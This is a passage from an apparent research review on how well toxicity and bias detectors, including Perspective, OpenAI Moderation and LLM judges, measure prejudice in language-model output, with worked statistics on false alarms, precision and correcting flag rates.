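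Agreement among annotators tracks the detector's scores a little better. The annotators agreed most about LGBTQ bias and least about occupation, which are also the detector's best and worst categories. If people can't agree on what counts as bias about someone's job, a detector will learn from inconsistent labels, and some of its reasonable answers will count as errors in the test. But age is an exception, with high agreement and a low F1, and six categories are too few to show whether agreement explains the scores. Singh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and no one can test it on KoMultiText without agreement figures for each type of bias.

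False alarms about group names recur across detectors. The film detector flagged a character's harmless remark about "my white friend, Louis", just as Detoxify flagged the sentence about gay people and the ToxicBias model flagged the one about the Quran. There is experimental evidence that the training texts contribute to this problem, because changing them reduced it for both Detoxify and ToxicBias.

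There is much less evidence on the effect of the number of examples. Majumdar and colleagues weighted rare categories more heavily, which makes better use of the examples a developer has but doesn't show how much new ones would help. Choi and colleagues could test this on their existing data by training on 1,000, 2,000 and then all 4,217 of the "others" comments. If F1 had stopped rising by the end, collecting more comments of the same kind would waste the annotators' time.

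## Detectors trained on human writing applied to model output

Most detectors were trained on tweets, forum posts or Wikipedia comments, and language models write differently from the people who post there. A model usually spells correctly, rarely uses slurs and sometimes declines to answer. A refusal can name a group and contain the words "harmful statements" without attacking anyone. Prejudice in a model's replies is often polite and implied, like the advice against hiring older applicants. A model may also swear only for emphasis, like the chatbot that was pleased about the stubborn bug.

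A chatbot's reply can also run to several hundred words, and one biased sentence is then a small part of the text the detector scores. By comparison, comments in Civil Comments, a collection that Hartmann and colleagues describe as having longer texts, average 48 words.

Some of these differences make detection easier. Misspelling is a common way to disguise swear words, for example, so correct spelling makes them easier to find. Prejudice is harder to detect, because polite wording removes most of the clues to it.

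### Eight detectors on six models

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate speech detectors on texts that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and four open models wrote about 34 identity groups. Two annotators labelled each text, and a third joined when they disagreed. The annotators followed the United Nations' definition of hate speech, which covers pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of who they are. Their agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.846).

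The researchers removed 3,178 refusals from the 11,016 texts. Annotators labelled 3,641 (46%) of the remaining 7,838 as hateful. This share doesn't measure how often the models write hate speech in ordinary use, because the researchers sought it out.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts. The human-written texts are Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments from the MHS dataset.

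| Detector | All six models | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.824 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.658 | 0.632 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.710 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
| Detoxify (original) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.598 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
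| Detoxify (unbiased) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.584 | 0.543 |

All eight detectors did better on the models' combined texts than on human comments. Scores were generally lowest on GPT-4's texts, but even there only Perspective did worse than on human comments.

One likely reason is that hateful text from a model is more predictable. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, had Llama 3 and Qwen models write toxic versions of neutral sentences and found that the models kept reusing a small set of insults. A detector that recognises those insults will do well. Another possible reason is that the model texts were labelled more consistently, since specialists labelled them, while thousands of Mechanical Turk workers labelled the human comments. A detector can't score well against inconsistent labels.

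Shen and colleagues also used t-SNE to map the texts in two dimensions. Human comments are widely scattered and partly overlap with the models' texts, while GPT-4's texts lie further away. But t-SNE mainly preserves which texts are close neighbours, so large distances on the map mean little.

### Swearing mistaken for hate

Perspective's macro F1 fell from 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 to 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to profanity, which appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 53% of GPT-4's. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts dropped from 0.815 to 0.463.

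These figures are enough to estimate how many hateful texts Perspective missed:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful texts | 1,079 | 321 |
| Missed by Perspective (estimate) | about 70 | about 7 |
| Harmless texts | 422 | 726 |
| Wrongly flagged | 78 | 390 |
| Share of harmless texts wrongly flagged | 18% | 54% |
| Share of harmless texts with profanity | 17% | 53% |

Perspective found about 98% of GPT-4's hateful texts, compared with 94% of GPT-3.5's. Shen and colleagues conclude that detectors struggle to classify hate speech from newer models. In Perspective's case, the difficulty with GPT-4 was that it flagged texts that weren't hateful, rather than that it missed hateful ones.

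The last two rows are very close for both models. The simplest explanation is that Perspective flagged exactly the texts that contain swearing, but the rows don't prove this because the paper doesn't report how the two groups overlap. This explanation is worrying because Shen and colleagues used Perspective's "identity attack" score, which is for hateful comments about someone's identity, not its profanity score.

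About half of the fall in Perspective's F1 from GPT-3.5's texts to GPT-4's comes from the different mix of hateful and harmless texts. Hateful texts made up 72% of GPT-3.5's usable output but only 31% of GPT-4's, so a larger share of GPT-4's texts were harmless ones that Perspective could flag by mistake. If GPT-4's texts had had the same mix as GPT-3.5's, the same error rates would have given a macro F1 of about 0.75.

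Shen and colleagues also report that GPT-4's texts were harder to read and used a more varied vocabulary. The evidence on vocabulary is weak because they divided the number of different words by the total, and this ratio tends to be higher for smaller collections. GPT-4 had fewer usable texts than GPT-3.5, and they were shorter on average.

One of GPT-4's texts uses several swear words while praising women for being amazing at multitasking. The annotators labelled it harmless, but OpenAI's Moderation flagged it as hate, which is a false alarm by the annotators' definition. The text does contain a flattering stereotype about women, so a bias detector might reasonably flag it, but the swearing should play no part in that decision.

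TweetHate handled such texts better, and its score fell only from 0.840 to 0.824 between the two models. Its developers trained it on 13 collections of tweets, which may have included plenty of casual swearing. Whether detectors get worse with newer models therefore depends heavily on the detector, and the evidence that they do comes from a single comparison between an older and a newer model from the same company.

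### Large differences between groups

Perspective's macro F1 on the models' texts ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. On human comments, it ranged from 0.619 for migrant workers to 0.847 for bisexual people.

A group that is easy for a detector in human comments can be hard in model output:

| Group | Human comments | Models' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Bisexual people | 0.847 | 0.751 |
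| Lesbians | 0.836 | 0.675 |
| Gay people | 0.804 | 0.667 |
| Straight people | 0.757 | 0.834 |

Among these four groups, Perspective was weakest on straight people in human comments but strongest on them in the models' texts. A developer who checked it only on human comments would have missed this reversal. Each group had between 219 and 241 model texts, so chance could explain a gap of a few points but is unlikely to explain one of 16.

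Shen and colleagues also replaced words one at a time and measured how the scores changed. "Gay" was the most influential word for Perspective, Moderation and TweetHate. Other influential words included "lesbian", "whites" and "inferior". A group's name helps identify whom a text is about, but it shouldn't by itself make the text look hateful.

### Running the test again

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the work with the original texts and with new ones. On the original texts, their overall results were close to the published ones for most detectors. TweetHate again came first, with an F1 of 0.844, and Perspective scored 0.819.

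Some of the differences they report come only from how F1 was calculated. They calculate it for hateful texts alone, while Shen and colleagues averaged the scores for hateful and harmless texts. For example, they describe every detector as improved on GPT-3.5, with Perspective rising to 0.933. But based on the error counts estimated above, Perspective's F1 on GPT-3.5's hateful texts was already about 0.93.

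The same mismatch may explain why their scores on human comments look much worse (0.484 instead of 0.679 for Perspective). But it can't explain everything, because Perspective also fell from 0.855 to 0.709 on Baichuan2's texts, and those two figures could describe the same predictions only if its F1 on the harmless texts were a perfect 1.

Becker and colleagues also chose new thresholds to maximise F1, and found that nearly every detector did very badly with them on texts about gay people. Perspective flagged 87 hateful texts correctly and 508 harmless ones by mistake, so only 15% of its flags were right. One of the harmless texts was by someone who was glad to be gay and thought being straight would be awful. The problem disappeared when the researchers went back to the original results, so they attribute it to their thresholds.

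They don't state which texts these counts come from. The caption of the relevant chart names the original HateBench set, but that is impossible:

| Set of texts | About gay people | Hateful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original HateBench set | 222 | 84 | 138 |
| New set | 314 | 139 | 175 |
| Both together | 536 | 223 | 313 |
| Perspective's flags | 595 | 87 | 508 |

The two sets together have too few harmless texts to produce 508 false alarms. The only other texts in the study are the nearly 40,000 human-written MHS comments, so the counts probably come from those, unless they are wrong. If so, they are evidence that a badly placed threshold can silence gay people on a forum, but they don't show how Perspective treats a chatbot's replies about gay people. Perspective's score of 0.667 in the original study suggests a weakness there too.

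### Newer models that wrote no hate speech

Becker and colleagues collected 16,524 texts from nine models for their new set. GPT-5-nano, GPT-OSS and the version of GPT-4 then available produced no hateful texts. GPT-5-nano gave 1,521 refusals and 315 harmless texts. Mistral-Instruct, also a newer model, produced 1,253 hateful texts, more than any other.

Becker and colleagues write that performance on newer models "such as GPT4 or GPT5" is still significantly worse than on GPT-3.5. Their GPT-4 figures come from the original texts, some of which are hateful. They publish no figures for GPT-5-nano. That model wrote no hateful texts, so neither recall nor a meaningful F1 can be calculated for it, and no figures could show that detectors are worse at finding hate in its output.

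The paper could have reported how often each detector wrongly flagged GPT-5-nano's 315 harmless texts, which would have been useful because false alarms caused Perspective's trouble with GPT-4.

Both studies leave out refusals. This makes sense for a test of hate detection, but an operator's detector has to process refusals too, so results on them would also have been useful. If a detector wrongly flags 63 of the 315 harmless texts, its false alarm rate is 20%. If it flags none of the refusals, the rate over all 1,836 replies is only 3.4%. The rate could instead be much higher if words in the refusals, such as "harmful" and the names of groups, trigger the detector.

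### A language model as the labeller

Shen and colleagues labelled their texts by hand, but Becker and colleagues had too many to do that, so they used GPT-5-mini, another OpenAI model. They first tested it on the original 7,838 texts, where its labels matched the human labels 86.4% of the time.

GPT-5-mini labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful but only 270 hateful texts as harmless. In total it counted 4,090 hateful texts, 12% more than the annotators did. Any study that used these labels to measure how much hate speech models write would overstate the amount.

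A mismatch is more likely to be the labeller's error when the human annotators agree with each other. GPT-5-mini's labels differed from the human labels most often on OPT's texts (28.9%), but people also found these hard to judge, with an alpha of only 0.61. On GPT-4's texts the annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.961), and GPT-5-mini's labels still differed from theirs 16.7% of the time. Harmless swearing may again be the cause, although the instructions included a warning, with an example, that profane language isn't necessarily hateful.

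The labeller, GPT-5-mini, also performed unevenly across groups. Its F1 was 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.761 for texts about Black people, but 0.959 for texts about Christians. Part of the gap arises because 61% of the texts about Christians were hateful, compared with 36% of those about Asian people. If GPT-5-mini had made errors at the same rates for both of these groups, its F1 would have been about 0.90 for texts about Christians and 0.82 for texts about Asian people, a gap of 8 points instead of the observed gap of more than 20.

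Using one company's model to label the test data may also favour that company's detector. On the original texts with human labels, OpenAI's newer detector, omni-Moderation, had an F1 of 0.838, just behind TweetHate. On the new texts with GPT-5-mini's labels, its F1 rose to 0.891, while TweetHate's fell to 0.824. Becker and colleagues think this is probably because the labelling model and the detector both come from OpenAI. Two models from one developer may well have learned similar criteria for hate.

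But the score of OpenAI's older detector, text-Moderation, fell from 0.838 to 0.824. The texts changed along with the labels, so omni-Moderation may simply be better at classifying the new texts. Becker and colleagues could test this with existing data, since the original texts now have both human and GPT-5-mini labels. If omni-Moderation gained more than other detectors when only the labels changed, the labels would be the cause.

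### False alarms for group names and dialect

Like Detoxify, commercial services flag some harmless texts because the texts name a group. Hartmann and colleagues tested five services for this in 2024 by changing only the group named in a sentence. Sentences with a word for an LGBTQ group scored higher than those with a word for the majority, in every service and in both sets of sentences tested. Words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly.

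Google's moderation service produced the most extreme result. Hartmann and colleagues gave it 400 texts about Jewish people from ToxiGen, a dataset written partly by a language model. Half of the texts were hateful, but the service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Two of the researchers also read a sample of 928 false alarms from the five services to find the cause of each. Neutral sentences that merely named a group accounted for 27% of Microsoft's false alarms and 15% of OpenAI's, but only 6% of Perspective's. Harmless profanity accounted for 2% to 6%. That share is probably low because hardly any of the test texts contain friendly swearing, which would explain why it seems to contradict the results for GPT-4.

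The two readers judged that 13% of Perspective's false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's were hateful texts with the wrong label.

Dialect causes similar errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews this research, including 2019 experiments by Sap and colleagues in which detectors were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect, so part of the problem was in the training labels. Also in 2019, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found the same kind of bias in all five.

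*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. The classifier's average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. The larger ratio is not necessarily the more serious problem. If the average identity hate scores were 0.001 and 0.0088, both would be far below a normal threshold, and the ratio would have little practical effect.

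Reclaimed slurs are even harder to classify, because the same word can be friendly or hostile. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compares Perspective's identity-attack scores with the judgements of people from the communities concerned. The biggest disagreements included a post that repeated several slurs to mock people who use them, a British use of a slur to mean a cigarette, and a paraphrase of a song lyric.

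Large language models haven't solved the problem of judging reclaimed slurs. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit, tested four general models and four systems built for moderation. None reliably agreed with community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The general models and the moderation systems performed about the same.

All of this evidence comes from human posts. Chatbots usually answer in standard English, so dialect and reclaimed slurs matter mostly when a model writes fiction, quotes or translates someone, or adapts to the user's writing style. A novelist whose characters speak African American English could find far more of a model's drafts blocked than one whose characters don't. Group names matter in many more contexts, since a model can't answer a question about the history of gay rights without using the word "gay".

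### Prejudice in polite language

Detectors make the opposite error on politely worded prejudice, which they often miss. Hartmann and colleagues report that on ToxiGen, where much of the hateful text is implicit, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's service missed 33.2% and wrongly flagged 5.6%. Perspective's threshold was clearly too high for these texts. Its AUROC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful texts but also flagged more harmless ones.

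Implicit wording seems to affect detection more than whether a person or a model wrote the text. On SBIC, a dataset of prejudiced posts written by people, Perspective missed 55% of the hateful texts and OpenAI's service missed 53%, which was worse than the OpenAI service's result on ToxiGen. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" also lowered scores, even in sentences that were insulting as a whole.

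*They are uncultured* (2024) reports a test much closer to the advice on hiring older applicants. Eight language models wrote 1,920 conversations in which two colleagues discuss a job applicant of another race or caste. In one, a speaker points out that the team is mostly White and worries that the applicant "might have trouble communicating with them". GPT-4-Turbo labelled 69% of the conversations about caste and 48% of those about race as containing at least one kind of harm.

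Perspective's scores were mostly below 0.3, the level at which its documentation recommends human review. This is only partly a failure, because many of the conversations were harmless and should have scored low. Detoxify scored practically all of them close to 0, so it must have missed nearly all the prejudice.

The researchers also used ConvoKit, a tool that measures politeness, and it rated the conversations as moderately to highly polite. They count this as another failure to detect harm, but the conversations were polite, so the tool arguably measured politeness correctly. Operators shouldn't treat politeness as a sign that a reply is free of prejudice.

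GPT-4-Turbo's labels agreed fairly well with those of experts on 100 conversations, with a macro F1 between 0.75 and 0.93 depending on the kind of harm. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried 31 prompts on the same 100 conversations and kept the best. GPT-4-Turbo was also one of the eight models that wrote the conversations. It labeled its own output as nearly free of harm, which is weaker evidence than the same result from a different judge would be.

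### How little a profanity score reveals about bias

Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *Fifty Shades of Bias*, measured more directly how closely scores for rude language track bias. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,000 sentences with varying amounts of gender bias. Twenty annotators saw four sentences at a time and picked the most and least biased. A sentence's rating is the share of times they picked it as most biased minus the share of times they picked it as least biased, rescaled from 0 to 1.

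The table shows how closely several automatic scores correlated with these human ratings. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Perspective, profanity | 0.14 |
| Perspective, insult | 0.26 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 0.32 |
| BERT trained to detect gender bias | 0.41 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 0.44 |
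| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 |

Squaring the correlations shows that profanity scores account for about 2% of the variation in bias scores, and identity attack scores for 20%. The profanity figure might be higher in a collection with more swearing, since a score that hardly varies can't correlate strongly with anything. But a profanity score is nearly useless for measuring bias in these sentences, which resemble the way a chatbot normally expresses prejudice.

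GPT-4's ratings agree with human ratings almost as well as human ratings agree with each other. When Hada and colleagues randomly split the annotators' answers into two halves, the ratings from the two halves had a correlation of 0.86. GPT-4 had an advantage over Perspective, though, because its prompt included eight sentences with their human ratings.

GPT-4 ranked two sentences in the opposite order from people, apparently because it did not detect a stereotype about women that people noticed. The first sentence blames a slow journey on a woman who insisted on stopping everywhere and took forever to get ready. People rated it 0.61 and GPT-4 rated it 0.25. The second describes a man's boring room. People rated it 0.10 and GPT-4 rated it 0.38.

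### How spelling mistakes mislead model judges

Large models are better than older detectors at recognising polite prejudice, but irrelevant features of a text can mislead them too. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how typing errors affect the judgements of four models. The models read 3,822 replies to questions that invite a stereotype, such as which of two named employees lacked stamina, and judged whether each reply favoured one of the two answers or neither. They then judged the same replies with typing errors added but the content unchanged.

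The table shows the results when the program tried to corrupt 30% of the words. "Biased" here means only that the judge thought the reply picked one of the two people.

| Judge | Neutral became biased | Biased became neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

With typing errors added, Llama found bias in about 11% of the replies it had previously called neutral, but it changed only about 0.1% of its biased verdicts to neutral. It switched roughly another 10% of its biased verdicts from one person to the other. For GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four judges, changes from neutral to biased were only slightly more common than the reverse. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge has to understand a whole reply to call it neutral, whereas a single readable fragment can be enough to make it look biased. This explanation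 fits the results, but they didn't test it separately.

A judge's sensitivity to spelling mistakes matters most when a researcher compares people with models. Forum posts contain many more spelling mistakes than chatbot replies, so a weak judge could rate the posts as more biased even if the content were the same. The researcher can easily check for this by adding typing errors to some of the chatbot's replies and seeing whether the judge rates them as more biased.

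With several kinds of errors combined, judges most often switched from neutral to biased on questions about religion (102 times) and disability (101), and least often on gender (39). Llama and Qwen made 88% of all these switches, so the ranking mainly describes weak judges. The experiment measures only whether verdicts are stable. Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the original verdicts were correct, or whether the person a judge picked after switching matched the stereotype.

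## From flagged texts to claims about a language model

To support a claim such as "model A is less biased than model B", a researcher usually gives both models the same prompts, runs a detector on their answers and combines the scores into one figure per model. The gap between the two figures may come from the models, from how the researcher combined the scores, or from the mistakes the detector makes on each model's writing.

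### From many scores to one figure

The flag rate is the share of a model's texts that a detector scores at or above a threshold, usually 0.5. When the detector measures toxicity, Gallegos and colleagues call this share the toxic fraction. *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) computes the same share with a stereotype classifier and calls it the stereotype fraction.

A flag rate can include more kinds of text than its label suggests. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) uses Detoxify and counts a text as toxic if its score in any category exceeds 0.5. One of the categories is obscenity, so a reply that swears but expresses no social bias could raise the toxicity figure in a study of social bias.

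The mean score needs no threshold, but very different models can have the same mean. A model's mean is 0.10 if every text it writes scores 0.10, but also if one text in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) introduced a measure of a model's worst behaviour, called expected maximum toxicity. The model completes each prompt $k$ times, here 25, and only the highest score counts. The result is the average of these maximums over all prompts:

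$$\text{EMT} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\;\max_{1\le i\le k} t(c_{p,i})$$

Here $P$ is the set of prompts, $c_{p,i}$ is the $i$-th completion of prompt $p$, and $t$ is the detector's score. A companion measure, toxicity probability, is the share of prompts with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or more.

All five models in *RealToxicityPrompts* had a toxicity probability near or above 0.5 on harmless prompts. This metric is the probability that at least one of 25 completions is flagged, so a value of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the texts were toxic. If every completion had the same independent chance of being flagged, a chance of 2.7% would be enough to give a toxicity probability of about 0.5.

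Both measures also rise with the number of completions per prompt. For a model with a flag rate of 3%, toxicity probability would be 14% with five completions, 26% with ten and 53% with 25. Researchers have used all three settings. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) uses ten completions, and HELM, a large public benchmark from Stanford, uses five.

Taking the worst of 25 scores also picks out the detector's worst mistakes. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless texts at random, a model that never writes anything toxic still gets a toxicity probability of about 40%.

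A researcher can measure bias more directly by varying the group named in the prompt and comparing the scores. The simplest version that Gallegos and colleagues describe is the absolute difference between two groups' mean scores. Because the difference is absolute, a model that writes more harshly about women can get the same result as one that writes more harshly about men.

Wald and Pfahler (2023), in *Exposing Bias in Online Communities through Large-Scale Language Models*, trained copies of one model on posts from six online communities, including a stock-trading forum and two religious forums. They compared the copies by the gaps in scores between groups within each copy. They mostly avoided comparing raw scores between copies, because some communities are ruder about everything.

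Comparing a model's flag rates across groups removes the effect of a generally rude style but not of the group names themselves. If the word "gay" raises a detector's false alarm rate from 5% to 10%, an unbiased model will show a gap of about five percentage points. Comparing two models' gaps cancels most of that error if both models use the word equally often.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 5% of unbiased texts. The table shows its results on 10,000 texts from a collection with a lot of bias and 10,000 from one with very little.

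| | 20% biased | 0.5% biased |
|---|---|---|
| Biased texts | 2,000 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,800 | 45 |
| Unbiased texts | 8,000 | 9,950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 400 | 498 |
| Flag rate | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Precision | 82% | 8% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Only the prevalence differs, yet precision falls from 82% to 8%. With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and prevalence $\pi$, the general formula is

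$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$$

Precision measured on a test set in which one-fifth of the texts are biased therefore does not predict precision on the output of a chatbot that rarely writes anything biased.

The false alarms also make differences between models harder to detect. If a second model writes biased text 1% of the time, twice as often as the first, the detector flags 5.85% of its texts, compared with 5.4% of the first model's. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a researcher would need about 46,000 texts from each model, compared with about 4,700 if the detector were perfect.

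### Working back to the true rate

If the researcher knows the detector's error rates, the true rate can be recovered from the flag rate. The flag rate $p$ is made up of the biased texts that the detector finds and the unbiased ones that it wrongly flags:

$$p = r\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (r-f)\pi$$

Subtracting $f$ and dividing by $r-f$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p-f}{r-f}$$

For the rarer kind of bias in the table, this is (5.425 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 0.5%, which is correct.

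Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models that grade other models' answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that recall must exceed the false alarm rate, which means the judge must be better than random guessing.

When bias is rare, the correction needs a precise false alarm rate. If the actual rate were 5% but the researcher used 4%, the formula would estimate that 1.7% of texts are biased. Using 6% would give −0.7%, which is impossible. Checking 1,000 unbiased texts by hand isn't enough to rule out either mistake, since 50 false alarms among them give a 95% interval of 3.8% to 6.5%.

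*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. In simulations with 200 human labels and a judge with 90% recall and a 30% false alarm rate, these intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few true values where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

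They also give a rule for choosing which texts to label. For the detector and the 0.5% rate above, the rule suggests labeling about twelve unbiased texts for every biased one, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate.

Anyone with the labelled texts could skip the detector and count the biased ones. Lee and colleagues work out when this is better. In the example, their formula favours the detector if 20% of texts are biased. At 0.5%, the human count has about one-thirteenth of the variance of the corrected estimate, even if the detector is run on unlimited extra texts. The two methods do equally well at a true rate of about 8%. When bias is rare, the detector is therefore more useful for finding examples than for estimating how many there are.

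When a detector has low recall, a flag rate near zero is compatible with a low true rate or a fairly high one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks the work of automated agents and catches about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In one test it flagged nothing, so the correction had no flags to use. A flag rate near zero from Perspective would be just as ambiguous for politely worded prejudice, most of which it misses.

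### When one model draws more false alarms

The correction assumes that the detector makes mistakes at the same rates on the texts it was checked on and the texts it now reads. Suppose a second model is biased in 0.5% of its texts, like the first, but mentions social groups more often and therefore draws false alarms on 10% of its unbiased texts. Its flag rate is

$$0.90\times 0.005+0.10\times 0.995 = 10.4\%$$

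This is nearly double the first model's 5.4%, although the two models are equally biased. If the researcher corrects both figures with the first model's error rates, the comparison gets worse, because 6.4% of the second model's texts then appear biased, nearly 13 times the first model's rate.

Such a difference occurred in the hate speech tests described earlier, where Perspective wrongly flagged 18% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and 54% of GPT-4's.

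Lee and colleagues defend reusing error rates on new texts because the correction still works when prevalence changes, as long as the judge's behaviour stays the same. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when that behaviour differs between the models being judged. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions whose true answers were known. On biology, Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with error rates shared across both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval entirely below zero.

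The correction divides by recall minus the false alarm rate, so a small difference between the two greatly magnifies any error. The difference was only 0.09 for that judge on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. It is 0.85 for the detector in the example above, so errors in its corrected figures would be magnified less, though the figures would still be wrong.

Fiedler recommends publishing this difference for each model, with an interval, and weakening the claim if the values are low or far apart. Similar values don't guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics, where the models were practically tied, the values looked acceptable, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 9 points.

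A safer method is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of each model's own texts, and the researcher adjusts the share they find by using the detector's results on the rest:

$$\hat\pi = \text{human share} + \lambda\,(\text{flag rate on all texts} - \text{flag rate on labelled texts})$$

The weight $\lambda$ depends on how informative the detector is. For the detector in the example, $\lambda$ should be about 0.8 if 20% of texts are biased but only 0.08 if 0.5% are, so the method gives the detector little weight when bias is that rare. In the biology test, the method correctly found Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead, at 14.9 points.

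The method needs new human labels for every new model, and the labelled texts have to be a random sample. Lee and colleagues show that the standard version gives biased results if the share of positives differs between the labelled texts and the rest.

### Comparing groups of texts

*Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) looks for similar problems in comparisons between groups of documents. Its classifier detects 19 values, such as security and achievement, in political manifestos and news articles. The same arithmetic applies to bias classifiers, and Yeste and Rosso could check every estimate against expert labels for 14,569 test sentences.

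If a classifier has the same recall $r$ and false alarm rate $f$ in two groups, the difference between their flag rates is the true difference multiplied by $r-f$. In Yeste and Rosso's example, a value appears in 14% of manifesto sentences and 6% of news sentences. A classifier with a recall of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5% flags 11.3% and 7.7%. The flag rates therefore differ by 3.6 points instead of 8, and the correction recovers the 8-point difference.

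On the real data, the correction instead inflated the differences between manifestos and news by a factor of 2.6 to 3.9, depending on the version. The classifier's error rates differed between the two kinds of text. For a value about equality and justice, it wrongly flagged 8.1% of manifesto sentences without the value but only 2.8% of news sentences without it. The true gap for this value was 10.2 points, but the corrected estimate was 30.4.

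The choice of threshold also affected the counts. The classifier found 39% too few mentions of values at the default threshold of 0.5, and 28% too many at the threshold that maximised macro F1. The total came to within 1% when thresholds were set so that the classifier flagged each value as often as the annotators did, and F1 did not fall. These thresholds also gave accurate estimates of the differences between manifestos and news, but only because two errors happened to cancel.

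Correcting each group's flag count with its own labelled documents worked best in comparisons between texts in nine languages, where the plain counts were poor. With about 58 labelled documents per language, the correction found 86% of the clear differences, while counting flags found 49%. With about 22, it still found more of them than counting did, but with six it did worse. Some of the gain may be artificial, because a different team annotated each language and the correction also fits each team's labelling habits.

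Yeste and Rosso give another reason to distrust significance tests on flag rates. When they averaged the classifier's probabilities instead of counting flags, 13 differences between manifestos and news were significant, but 5 of these were not significant in the expert labels. Their intervals accounted for the choice of documents but not for a classifier that errs in one direction. A researcher with 100,000 chatbot replies can likewise get a very narrow interval around the wrong figure.

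### Ten years of the Perspective API

Many published claims about toxic language models rely on a single detector, Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a short text separately for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. It is free, covers 18 languages and at its peak handled 500 million requests a day, many from newspaper comment sections.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it:

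| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare other detectors with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training text | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

Most researchers kept only the toxicity score and turned it into a yes-or-no label. Some then drew conclusions about hate speech or political incivility, which the score doesn't measure. When political scientists compared the score with human labels for incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33.

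Even as a measure of toxicity, the score is hard to interpret. Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people away, but its instructions let annotators apply the label if a comment met either condition. Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, according to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, and Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention this. That is fewer than 100 English words, so a biased remark near the end of a long chatbot reply would not affect the score.

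Jigsaw scaled the scores on a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. At best, then, a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in a collection with that mix. If only 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, the same score corresponds to a chance of about 4%. Hartmann and colleagues add that the scores don't represent the share of annotators who would call a text toxic, and that papers often don't report the threshold they used.

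### The same texts with new scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, without version numbers and often without an announcement. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by scoring old texts again. They started with the roughly 100,000 sentences of *RealToxicityPrompts*, each of which its creators had split into a prompt and a continuation and scored by 2020. In February 2023, the number of prompts that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a drop of 49%, but those two counts give 46%.)

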